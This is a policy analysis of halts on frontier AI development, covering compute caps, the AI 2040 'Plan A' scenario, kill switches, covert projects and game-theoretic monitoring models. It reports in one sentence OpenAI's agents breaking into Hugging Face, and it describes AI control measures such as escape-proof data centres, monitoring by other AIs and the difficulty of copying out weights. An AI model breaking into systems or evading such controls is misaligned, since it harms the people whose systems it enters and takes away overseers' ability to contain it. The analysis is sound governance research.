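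Whether a halt stops reasoning training depends on how its rules count compute. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, so if its reasoning training used one-fifth as much compute as its pretraining, that stage took roughly 7 × 10²³. A ceiling of 10²⁴ on each new run would allow it if the base model already existed and its earlier compute did not count. A rule that added the two stages together would forbid it. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, and at that rate it would eventually exceed even the looser limit.

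People can get better answers from a model without further training by giving it more time on a question, or by having it try many times and keeping the best answer. OpenAI's o1, which combined reasoning training with longer thinking, scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, against 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4o's pretraining, although OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on that model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times more pretraining compute. But reasoning models need much more compute to run, so the supply of chips for inference would still limit this approach.

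Software around a model also makes it more useful. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives a model access to files, databases and other programs, and the gain comes from design choices instead of training. Such software is small and easy to copy. Developers could keep improving it throughout a halt, and a regulator who watched only data centres would not notice.

These gains need not produce a jump when the halt ends, because people could use them as soon as they appeared. They would instead reduce the delay from the halt while it was still in force. The jump comes from improvements that need a larger model or work much better with one. Reasoning training belongs to both groups. Developers could use it to strengthen existing models during a halt, then apply the improved recipe to a larger base model when the compute limit rose.

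### DeepSeek and the chip controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have since had less access to the best hardware than their American rivals, so their experience is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on research under a compute limit. In January 2025, months after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek released R1, which seemed to come close to o1 with less training compute.

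Barnett concludes from his catalogue that the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research. DeepSeek's record supports part of this. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett traces in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, though he warns that developers tend to cite their own work. The five include DeepSeekMoE, a design that activates only part of a network for each piece of text, and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running. A shortage of compute may have encouraged DeepSeek to look for such savings.

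But DeepSeek's research still used a lot of compute. Three of the five most compute-intensive innovations in Barnett's catalogue came from DeepSeek. The experiments behind its five contributions used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in total, around an eighth of what R1 took to train. A GPT-2-sized cap would have blocked all five. The export controls made compute scarcer but didn't cap it anywhere near the levels in the first table. *The Closing Window* also points to chip smuggling, which leaves outsiders unsure how much hardware Chinese developers have. So DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a developer can innovate with fewer chips than its rivals, but it is little evidence of what the same researchers could do with a fixed and much smaller allowance.

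Chinese developers were also following a frontier that kept moving. Before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning training could produce large gains, so DeepSeek knew the approach was worth pursuing even though it didn't have OpenAI's method. Developers behind the frontier can also read published research, hire experienced people, and train on text that stronger models produce. In an April 2026 newsletter listed under its *AI software progress*, Epoch AI discussed whether Chinese and open-model companies could compete with the frontier through distillation and talent.

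The lag between open models and the best closed ones can't, alone, tell us how much the open developers depend on the leaders. A follower that stays six months behind for two years has matched the leader's pace, but it could have done so by making its own discoveries or by mostly reproducing the leader's. We could see the difference only if the leader stopped. An independent follower would then pass the leader after about six months and continue at a similar speed, while a dependent one would catch up quickly and then slow down.

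The five DeepSeek innovations suggest that a Chinese developer would not stop altogether at that point, but they do not show how fast it would go. If the United States halted alone, the lag would be a reasonable first guess at how soon Chinese developers would reach the frozen frontier, but a poor guide to their progress afterwards. If the halt also bound China, Chinese developers would lose both an advancing frontier to follow and the chance to train large models of their own, which has not happened under export controls.

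## The five-year pause in AI 2040: Plan A

No government has yet bound American and Chinese developers to the same halt. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes year by year how one might go. The scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, developers would build superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper) in 2030 if governments did not act, but a deal between the United States and China delays it to 2040.

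Under the deal, governments hold back new algorithms but let the world's stock of AI chips grow about 10,000-fold in ten years. In Gan's one-year pause, by comparison, compute grows fourfold. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that the growth in chips makes the deal dangerous to break, because whoever broke it would have far more compute than anyone had when it began.

### From the deal to the pause

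In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the winner adopts a policy in 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, described five options in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. The United States could race ahead (Plan D), give up a few months of its lead over China for safety (Plan C), or do that while sabotaging or obstructing Chinese AI (Plan B). It could also agree with China to shut frontier development down (Plan S) or to continue slowly under mutual inspection (Plan A). Kokotajlo had by then raised his estimate of Plan A's chances from 15 to 18 percent, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

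*Executive summary*, a reader's digest of the scenario by hardlyworking1, describes a deal that begins with each country declaring its compute and the whole world stopping new training runs during a long negotiation. The two governments also take joint control of the supply of new chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote parts of the scenario, so his account is well informed but sympathetic. Owners then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect, and training resumes under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount.

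The growth rates in the table come from the plan's supplement on compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes them as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then 0.1 to 0.3.

| Period | What happens at the frontier | Growth of the world's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 to 2030 | Governments stop new training runs, negotiate and set up inspections | – |
| 2030 to 2033 | Both countries raise the ceiling together | About 5-fold a year |
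| 2034 to 2039 | AI matches top human professionals in nearly every field by 2035, then developers pause | 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year |
| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI systems, which soon start work on superintelligence | – |

The five-year pause runs only from about 2035 to 2040. Kokotajlo described Plan A as a controlled scale-up with pauses at several points, and stressed that it is not a stop until 2040 followed by a sprint. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Thomas Larsen, who led the project, made the same correction to a critic. Larsen said developers should reach top-expert level "quickly" and pause only then.

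In AI 2040: Plan A, superintelligence arrives ten years later than it would have without the plan. AI at the level of top experts arrives at least five years later, in 2035 instead of 2030 or earlier.

### What has to be true before anyone goes further

During the pause, millions to billions of expert-level AI systems work on alignment. Alexander says the case for safety rests mainly on control, which means keeping AI systems in data centres that they cannot escape even if they try. Connections to the outside are so slow that copying out a model's weights (the numbers that define it) would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch each action and report anything suspicious to people.

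The pause then ends in two steps. Around 2040 in the scenario, once people are very certain that the expert-level systems are fully aligned, governments give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons and the deal itself. Elected leaders and party officials keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence has to meet a higher bar, an alignment plan that will provably work for systems far above human ability. In the scenario, an intelligence explosion begins soon after the handover, with AI systems improving AI ever faster by doing the research themselves. Alexander says that this timing is only for the sake of the story, and that if the trusted systems asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them.

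So the 2040 date is illustrative, and the actual timing depends on a judgment about alignment. According to Alexander, that judgment has no set threshold, and the AI systems being judged would do most of the research behind it. Nate Soares doubts the plan for a related reason. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers, and he thinks people would be unlikely to listen to an honest warning to stop. But he thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

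AI 2040: Plan A doesn't propose waiting indefinitely either, because its authors expect the deal to break down eventually. Alexander cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The Washington Naval Treaty lasted 14 years. He also expects chips and algorithms to improve until small, easily hidden computers can train dangerous systems. A country that kept back the missing 1.5 percent of chips would put more pressure on the deal.

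### How fast things would go if the deal collapsed

Davidson compares the plan to holding a fire outside a city's gates while filling the city with wooden buildings. The fire is an intelligence explosion, and the wood, which he calls "dry tinder", is the compute that accumulates under the deal. Most of these chips would be doing permitted work, but a government that broke the deal could switch them to AI research.

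Davidson starts from three years in which compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which makes it about 100 times larger by the start of 2033. One more year at that rate and six at about 0.2 multiply it by roughly another 100, for a total rise of about 10,000-fold by 2040. He attributes to the AI Futures Project an estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold rise is two tenfold steps, so it makes the explosion about 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. A 10,000-fold rise is four steps, which gives 5⁴ = 625, and Davidson rounds this to 600.

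Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure, guessing that ten times the compute would make research about three times as fast and 100 times the compute would make it ten times as fast. Research speed would then grow with the square root of compute, as Gan also assumed. The table applies both rates to an explosion that would have lasted a year with 2030's compute.

| Collapse at the start of | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed at fivefold per tenfold | Length of the explosion | Speed at the square root | Length of the explosion |
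|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days | 10 times | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours | 100 times | 3.7 days |

The supplement's range for compute growth from 2034, 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, adds more uncertainty. By 2040, compute would be about 2,500 times its 2030 level at the low end and about 40,000 times at the high end. The speed would be between 240 and 1,600 times at Davidson's rate, and between 50 and 200 times at the square root (arithmetic). Even a speed of 50 times would compress a year into about a week.

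Such an explosion would shorten the calendar delay surprisingly little. Suppose that without a deal, a year-long explosion would have begun at the start of 2030. If the deal collapsed at the start of 2033 and research ran at its old speed, superintelligence would arrive three years late. At 25 times that speed, it would still arrive about two years late. However many chips had accumulated, they could shorten the delay by at most the length of the original explosion, here one year. But they would remove almost all the time people would have had to notice something going wrong and respond.

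A faster explosion matters more to those who think a slower one could go well. Davidson says that if the default course carries a 99 percent chance of extinction, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. If the chance is 10 percent, partly because a shortage of compute would prevent a runaway explosion, the build-up of compute could create a new danger. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not on the present course, so the objection should matter less to him than to someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy, though that person also has less reason to want Plan A.

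### Limits that chips can't remove

These estimates extend a guess about one tenfold step to four such steps, and they assume that more chips can speed up all research. Some research probably has to be done in sequence, like alignment research in Yudkowsky and Soares's account. A training run adjusts the model thousands of times or more, each time starting from the previous result, and more chips shorten each adjustment only up to a point. More chips also let a developer run a thousand experiments at once, but the next round still has to wait for their results.

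To estimate how much this could matter, suppose a given share of the year-long explosion is waiting time that extra chips cannot shorten, and the rest speeds up as before. The lower figure in each range uses Davidson's rate, and the higher figure uses the square root.

| Share of the year that chips cannot shorten | Explosion after a collapse in 2033 | Explosion after a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
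| None | 15 to 37 days | 14 hours to 3.7 days |
| 1 percent | 18 to 40 days | 4 to 7 days |
| 10 percent | 50 to 69 days | 37 to 40 days |

If waiting takes up 10 percent of research time, neither the disagreement between Davidson and Kokotajlo nor the extra 100-fold growth after 2033 matters much for 2040. If it takes up 1 percent, an explosion in 2040 would still be over within a week. Nobody has measured the share, and it could fall, since AI researchers with abundant compute would look for ways to wait less, such as training smaller models or trying many designs at once. Davidson's single day therefore looks too short to deserve much weight as a forecast, but a few weeks is hard to rule out.

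The plan's rules would also make some chips less useful in a fast intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo described data centres that serve customers and have such slow connections between chips that training on them would be very inefficient. A government that broke the deal could still use them to run AI researchers, but not large experiments, at least until engineers rebuilt the connections.

### Methods that everyone knows and nobody may use

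The deal also builds up a reserve of algorithms. Under the plan's "total research transparency", companies publish what happens in their training data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists architectures, training methods and alignment techniques among the published material. Data centres that serve customers stay private. A Consortium set up under the deal then decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use.

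Kokotajlo expects openness to help outside scientists spot unsafe training and to make favouritism by regulators easier to see. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, which he wants so that no single company or government controls all advanced AI. Davidson points out that openness would also let anyone who broke the deal use every forbidden method almost at once. A method that let the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers would act like another tenfold rise in compute, making research roughly three to five times as fast on the estimates above.

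Some methods could take effect "almost at once," but others would take longer. New software around a finished model, or a more efficient way to run it, could work within hours. A new network design would need a new training run, and developers might never have tested it at scale. Gundlach's experiments suggest that some of the best methods show their full value only in large models, so the Consortium could ban a method that turned out to be useless or leave a powerful one on the published list without noticing.

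One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed instead making it a crime to publish advanced AI research and giving access only to researchers with security clearances. The project replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety cases, though it was open to stricter rules if governments could limit these drawbacks. Another participant objected that if only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could use it without the other noticing. Secrecy would mean fewer people could use the reserve, but the two governments, which are the parties most able to break the deal, would still have it.

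A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute than frontier systems have historically been rare, and asks why Plan A would make them more likely. One possible reason is that the plan would have billions of expert-level AI systems at work by the late 2030s. Their main task would be alignment, but research on how to train a system safely can easily turn up ways to train it with less compute.

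### Mutually assured compute destruction

When Davidson commented on a draft of AI 2040: Plan A, he raised the danger of a fast collapse. A safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction was already planned. The United States would build nearly all of its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would work only while they received encrypted permission from the other country. If either side found that the other had broken the deal, it could shut down or destroy the other's new data centres.

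Kokotajlo calls the data centres' built-in kill switches a fail-safe and says Plan A could go ahead without them, at greater risk. He argues that if the deal broke down, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and the switches would allow the same destruction with less risk of a world war. If someone had sabotaged the switches, the location of the data centres would serve as a crude backup. Each side could easily seize the other's data centres near it, but their owners would probably destroy them first.

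The safeguard would destroy only chips built under the deal, and countries would keep in storage about as much compute as they had before it. If everything worked, the explosion would return to roughly its 2030 speed, although the published methods would still exist. The destruction would also have to be nearly complete. If 1 percent of the 2040 stock survived, that would be 100 times the 2030 stock, and research could run 10 to 25 times as fast.

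### Three doubts about it

Davidson doubts that a country could detect a violation quickly enough. A government could tamper with the monitoring equipment, begin its explosion in secret and copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres. Millions of expert-level AI systems could help it find weak points in the inspections, so he proposes guardrails to stop AI systems everywhere from doing such work. How much a delay in detection matters depends on the caps described above. If an explosion takes 14 hours, a delay of even a day is too long, but if it takes five or six weeks, inspectors who notice after a week might still stop it.

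He also doubts that the other side could destroy the data centres in time. A country planning to break the deal could disable the switches and send troops to defend its sites, so he suggests banning countries from keeping any military forces near their data centres. The deal would be harder to enforce with more than two powers. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would depend on China to destroy some of them, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

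His greatest worry is that governments would choose not to carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops both sides from attacking. Here, the same fear could protect the side that broke the deal. If the United States broke it and China destroyed American data centres, the United States could destroy Chinese ones, so China would have reason to hold back. Even after both countries' data centres were destroyed, the United States would be ahead. It would have started with a lead, might have saved its models, and would own about ten times as much older compute in storage as China, compared with about twice as much compute in use by 2040.

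Carrying out the threat would also do more damage every year. To stop a country from quickly rebuilding, its opponent would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, which Davidson says would amount to most of the physical economy. According to a footnote in the scenario, the world economy grows roughly 200-fold in the 2030s. Governments would therefore lose the most by destroying the compute around 2040, when leaving it intact would be most dangerous. Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would bomb data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. But Plan A would give AI systems such powers only after establishing that they are aligned, and this safeguard would be most useful in the years before then.

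Kokotajlo's answers deal mainly with the means of destruction. On whether governments would use the switches, he argues that they wouldn't in ordinary times, because a peacetime attack would crash both economies, but that they would if they feared a rival was about to build superintelligence and attack them. This is plausible for an open breakdown, such as a war over Taiwan in which both sides stop admitting inspectors. It is less convincing when the evidence of a hidden violation is ambiguous and a government has only days to decide whether to ruin its own economy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes before that point, and that countries would hesitate to sign a deal in which a failed negotiation could wipe out a growing part of their economy.

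*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson's criticism among those its writers appreciate, but accuses Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, of misrepresenting the plan. The threat also has some support from people who worry more about concentrated power. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers a switch that turns off computing for everyone to one that lets a few governments cut off people they dislike.

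### Freezing chips and letting software advance

Davidson proposes reversing the plan. Governments would ban new chip factories and data centres, then raise capabilities slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, there would be no vast stock of new chips to exploit, and nobody would need to threaten most of the world's economy to keep the peace.

Davidson sees two drawbacks to making AI stronger through better software instead of more compute. Adding compute is probably safer, because large models can reason in written words that people can check, while a smaller model with the same ability might have to reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that nobody can read. Software also leaks more easily than hardware, so it would help secret projects more. He suggests tighter security, a preference for algorithms that work only at large scale, and software that runs well only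 on the legal projects' hardware.

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use gives a rough idea of how slow such an approach would be. If compute for experiments stayed flat for ten years, efficiency that had been growing threefold a year would rise only 11-fold to 38-fold, compared with about 59,000-fold if the old trend continued (calculated from their assumptions). The 11-fold to 38-fold gain is also far smaller than the 10,000-fold growth of compute under Plan A, and developers would use it as it came instead of storing it up.

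But experiments are the equation's only input to research. Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which find better algorithms sooner. If the equation included that loop and nothing else changed, efficiency would rise between about 6,000-fold and 16,000-fold in ten years, matching the increase from chips in Plan A. Progress under a chip freeze would then be slow only if governments also limited the research that AI systems do, which is the kind of rule inspectors find hardest to enforce.

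Readers of Forethought's essay made a similar point. One thought the approach much less predictable, since somebody might discover a design that learned from far less data, and asked how the American and Chinese governments would ever agree on which research to allow. Today's systems are comparatively easy to regulate because training them takes a lot of compute. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion was more hopeful, estimating that tight limits on the supply of compute, without limits on algorithmic progress, could often gain 15 to 30 years.

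Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. His argument for freezing chips first is that governments could change their minds later. If unreadable models turned out to be too dangerous, they could build more data centres, though that would take time. A government that had started by building them would have to destroy enormously valuable property to reverse that decision. This is the strongest part of his case because it holds even if the lower estimates of speed are right. But it assumes that the freeze lasts long enough for governments to learn something, and a country that fell behind during the freeze would have a strong reason to start building again.

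### Dismantling the chip industry

Governments could also eliminate the reserve by destroying existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. This would be a strict version of Plan S, close to the option that Scher and colleagues considered but did not adopt. It might give a decade or more of warning. Nothing in Plan A could match that, even if every kill switch worked, because the switches would leave the chips of 2030 in place.

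The AI Futures Project calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. According to thezvi, the project rejects it because it expects such an agreement to be unstable and hard to sell. Plan A would offer governments rapid growth and medical advances in return for their patience, while Plan S, a shutdown, would mostly ask them to give things up. A hidden stock of chips would also confer a larger advantage under a shutdown, because the secret project would have no powerful legal systems to compete with. However, inspectors would have a simpler rule to enforce. They would look for chip factories and their equipment, which are few and large, and would not need to judge each year whether the next model was safe to train.

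## A secret project that reaches the frozen frontier

A hidden stock of chips changes little until someone secretly trains a system on it. When the secret comes out, the capabilities of the strongest known system may jump in a day, as in the earlier illustration of a project running at 40 percent of the normal rate. Developers elsewhere learn which methods worked. Countries that kept to the halt have reason to restart at once, with all the chips that accumulated while they waited.

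Restarting training after a secret project is discovered can shorten the halt's delay more than the project does. A project that only matches the frozen frontier does not advance the best known capabilities, but its discovery could end the halt. Suppose a country in Gan's takeoff model plans a 36-month halt from the start of the takeoff, discovers a secret rival after six months and returns to full speed. The halt then delays the last milestone by 2.4 months instead of 21.6 (both calculated from the formula for arrival dates).

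Governments would also find it hard to return to the earlier capability level. According to *The Closing Window*, once other countries know that a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, since the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. To contain a dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster able to run it. A second halt would therefore probably start from the secret project's level.

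### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models how long a secret project needs. Of the model's two countries, the leader has just reached the start of the takeoff and the follower is six months behind. Each month the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the remaining capability gap and at first supplies about 81 percent of the follower's progress.

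If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy. If the follower's own research continued at a constant rate, it would move at about 60 percent of its original speed after closing half the gap, and at less than 20 percent near the end. Diffusion alone would never fully close the gap, because each month it removes only a fraction of what is left. In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows, and it catches up after 12 months, twice the original lag.

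Nobody measured the 81 percent or the 12 months. The AI Futures Project judged that a rival four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped, and Gan chose the diffusion rate to fit. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is

(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. A 12-month catch-up and a six-month lag give a ratio of 2, so u is about 3.9 and diffusion supplies 80 percent of progress. With a lag of four months the share would be 94 percent, and with eight months it would be 58. The model is more informative about how the 12 months change during a halt than about whether 12 is the right number.

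### Why the time to respond shrinks

Suppose both countries now halt and comply for two years. The capability gap stays the same, but the follower's compute grows 16-fold, which would make its own research four times as fast under the square-root assumption. If the follower then secretly broke the agreement, it would reach the frozen frontier in 5.74 months instead of 12.

An inspection system that was fast enough on the first day of the halt can therefore become too slow. In Gan's example, a secret advance starts in month 12 and reaches the frontier 8.61 months later. Inspectors who take ten months to discover such an advance would have caught one that began at the start of the halt in time, but would catch this one too late.

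Whether governments would keep to such an agreement depends on what cheating is worth to them. Gan gives each country a score for each of four outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Score |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't answer | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The scores combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology, the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe, which rises from 10 percent if both countries pause to 40 percent if both race. If inspectors catch a cheating government before it reaches the frontier, the other country restarts and both race, which scores 1.0. If the probability of this is *p*, cheating scores 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. That falls to 2.5, the score for keeping the agreement, when *p* is about 32 percent.

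Deterrence therefore requires only that 32 percent chance of detection, but inspectors have to reach it within the follower's catch-up time. If the catch-up time halves, they must be about twice as likely to find a violation in any given month. Gan assumes the cost of monitoring rises in proportion. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so neither will accept a monitoring cost above that.

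| Month in which the secret advance begins | Months needed to reach the frozen frontier | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, enough monitoring would still be technically possible, but both governments would rather race than pay for it. This is what Gan means when he says cooperation is "supportable" only to month 18.9.

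The condition concerns governments' incentives to cheat, and meeting it offers limited safety. When monitoring is just good enough to deter cheating, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome throughout, so governments may not reach an agreement even when one could be sustained.

The date deserves little weight, because Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control used to calculate the scores. When he replaces the game's risks with those of his own takeoff scenario, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader facing that risk would rather stay paused than respond to a violation by restarting, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters violations. After some months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible,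 and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk, cooperation is worth less to both sides and can be sustained only until month 0.1. The finding that response time shrinks depends on fewer assumptions, mainly that the follower's usable compute keeps growing.

### What gives an agreement longer

Cheaper monitoring helps more than any other change Gan tries. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained through month 31.8. The calculation does not apply after that, because the halt in the example is planned to last 36 months and a secret project could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, governments would refuse the agreement from the start.

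The last supportable date also depends on how quickly the leader can respond. It falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a discovery, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. Having chips installed and staff ready therefore makes an agreement easier to keep. This fits what happened in 1961, when the Soviet Union was ready to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and the United States was not.

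The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk left after a 36-month halt by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. He applies the same proportional cut to the game, lowering the risk when both countries pause from 10 to 6.8 percent. This raises the value of pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6, so each country has less incentive to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. Cooperation can then be sustained through month 25.5. The agreement on safety research would stop helping if inspecting that research raised the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 percent.

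Faster chip growth works the other way. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last supportable date would be month 10.9.

All these dates assume a follower far weaker than the leader. A follower six months behind but with the leader's compute, starting on the first day, would catch up in 4.4 months even without any diffusion. It would repeat six months of the leader's progress with the larger stock of chips that the leader has now. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much at the original cost, but at half that cost an agreement could at least begin.

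If the two countries had equal capability, any secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead. Gan then has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead requires as much progress as a full-speed developer makes in the first 12 months of the takeoff, cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, cooperation can never be sustained.

### Five years on the same clock

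Plan A's five-year pause is longer than any of these agreements. If Gan's equations still hold, a follower that cheated near the end of the pause would reach the frozen frontier in little more than a month. Monitoring would then have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes (this report's calculation).

But Plan A also slows the growth of compute. The world's stock grows 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year during its pause, compared with fourfold in Gan's model. The halt in Gan's example fails once compute has grown about ninefold, which would take a little under five years at 1.6-fold a year, in the middle of Plan A's range, and a little over three at twofold. Slower chip growth alone could therefore make that halt last nearly as long as Plan A's pause.

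Two features of Plan A shorten that time further. Its rules raise the ceiling for both countries together, so they are nearly equal by the time of the pause, and in Gan's analysis time runs out sooner when the countries are nearly equal. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the agreement can last only until compute has grown about fourfold, which takes around three years at the middle rate. The pause also begins with AI at the level of top human experts, which could do research for a cheating government far better than the systems at the start of Gan's takeoff.

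### Plan A's covert project

Secret progress looks very slow in another calculation, from one branch of the AI 2040 scenario. In that branch, China signs the deal but keeps a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that even a country hiding 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion.

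Without a deal, superintelligence would be only a year or so away when the halt begins. The covert project is estimated to need more than ten years to do that year's work because it has far less compute, about 0.5 percent of the 100 million chips' worth that legal AI research was using. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the project works about 14 times more slowly and needs about 14 years. If tenfold compute makes research five times as fast, the rate Davidson used, it needs about 40 years.

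The same assumption has the opposite effect in the argument over Plan A's collapse. If research depends more strongly on compute, a small hidden project without the accumulated chips would move more slowly, but a government could move faster by taking them over.

| | Gan's follower | Plan A's covert project |
|---|---|---|
| What breaks the agreement | A country secretly continues its whole national programme | A government works with a small hidden stock of chips |
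| When the halt begins | When AI fully automates software engineering | About a year before that |
| Compute | Doubles every six months | About 500,000 H100-equivalents, with few or no additions |
| Help from others | Closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month | Published methods, though governments restrict progress on them |
| Goal | The frozen frontier | Superintelligence |
| Time needed | 12 months, falling to 5.7 | More than ten years |

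The difference in starting compute matters less than the growth of compute and the choice of goal. Gan's follower does as much research of its own as a developer with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, the follower at first works only about twice as fast as Plan A's covert project would. In Gan's model, with the same lag and diffusion, a project with a fixed 0.5 percent share would reach the frozen frontier in about 20 months, however long the halt had lasted (this report's calculation). Without diffusion, it would need about six years.

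A small project could therefore catch up within a couple of years if it got the leader's methods, but still need a decade or more to go much further. The two accounts are compatible because they cover different questions about different violations. A secret project with 500,000 chips is much harder for inspectors to find than a whole country resuming training in its declared data centres, but it would also progress much more slowly.

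In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project gives a reason the plan relies heavily on chips: "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". If capabilities rise mainly through more compute, a hidden project falls behind even if it can read every published method. Plan A accepts more danger from governments seizing the legal data centres in return for less danger from hidden projects.

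The size of the hidden compute stock is uncertain. A reader of that post quotes the plan's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could secure between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. With that many chips, one year of work would take about eight years instead of 14 if progress scales with the square root of compute. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

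It also says that covert projects become "much more worrying" if the deal begins once AI can automate software engineering, or later. Gan's halt begins when AI reaches that ability. Delaying an agreement by a year or two could therefore move the world from Plan A's slow case towards Gan's fast one, because a hidden project would start with a system that could do much of its research.

### What a secret system could do with legal chips

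A secret project's advantage also depends on what the rest of the world has. In a discussion of Plan A started by the AI Futures Project, one participant proposed dismantling the chip industry instead. The AI Futures Project thought this might be as good or better, but worried that hidden chips would give a larger advantage after a shutdown. It described a possible 2040 in which talks on restarting AI drag on while a covert project has improved its algorithms 10-fold to 100-fold and is a few years from automating AI research.

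The participant answered that neither government would be likely to try this if both feared AI enough to destroy their chip factories, and put the chance that spies would uncover such a project above 70 percent. The participant also thought Plan A was more vulnerable to covert projects. Training on hidden chips is slow, but the resulting system could be put to use quickly. Under Plan A, a country could take control of a few percent of the world's huge legal computing stock, run its secret system there and use existing robots and drones. After a dismantling, the same system would have much less to work with. Neither side had measurements to settle the disagreement, but legal chips can add to a jump caused by a secret system even if nobody used them to train it.

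Governments may also cheat for reasons other than winning. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China would gain from signing Plan A and running a covert project even if the project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. The reader therefore thinks the chance of this is much higher than 10 percent. The risk of detection would still discourage cheating, since China would lose the delay it had gained if the United States restarted.

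### Passing the frontier

Diffusion can bring a secret project up to the frozen frontier but not past it, because there is nobody ahead to learn from. To pass the frontier, the project must make new discoveries itself, and the other countries must stay halted for longer than it takes to catch up. They might stay halted because they haven't discovered the project, need time to restart, or decide not to restart. Gan shows that if they restart before the project catches up, and then advance at least as fast as the project can through its own research, they stay ahead.

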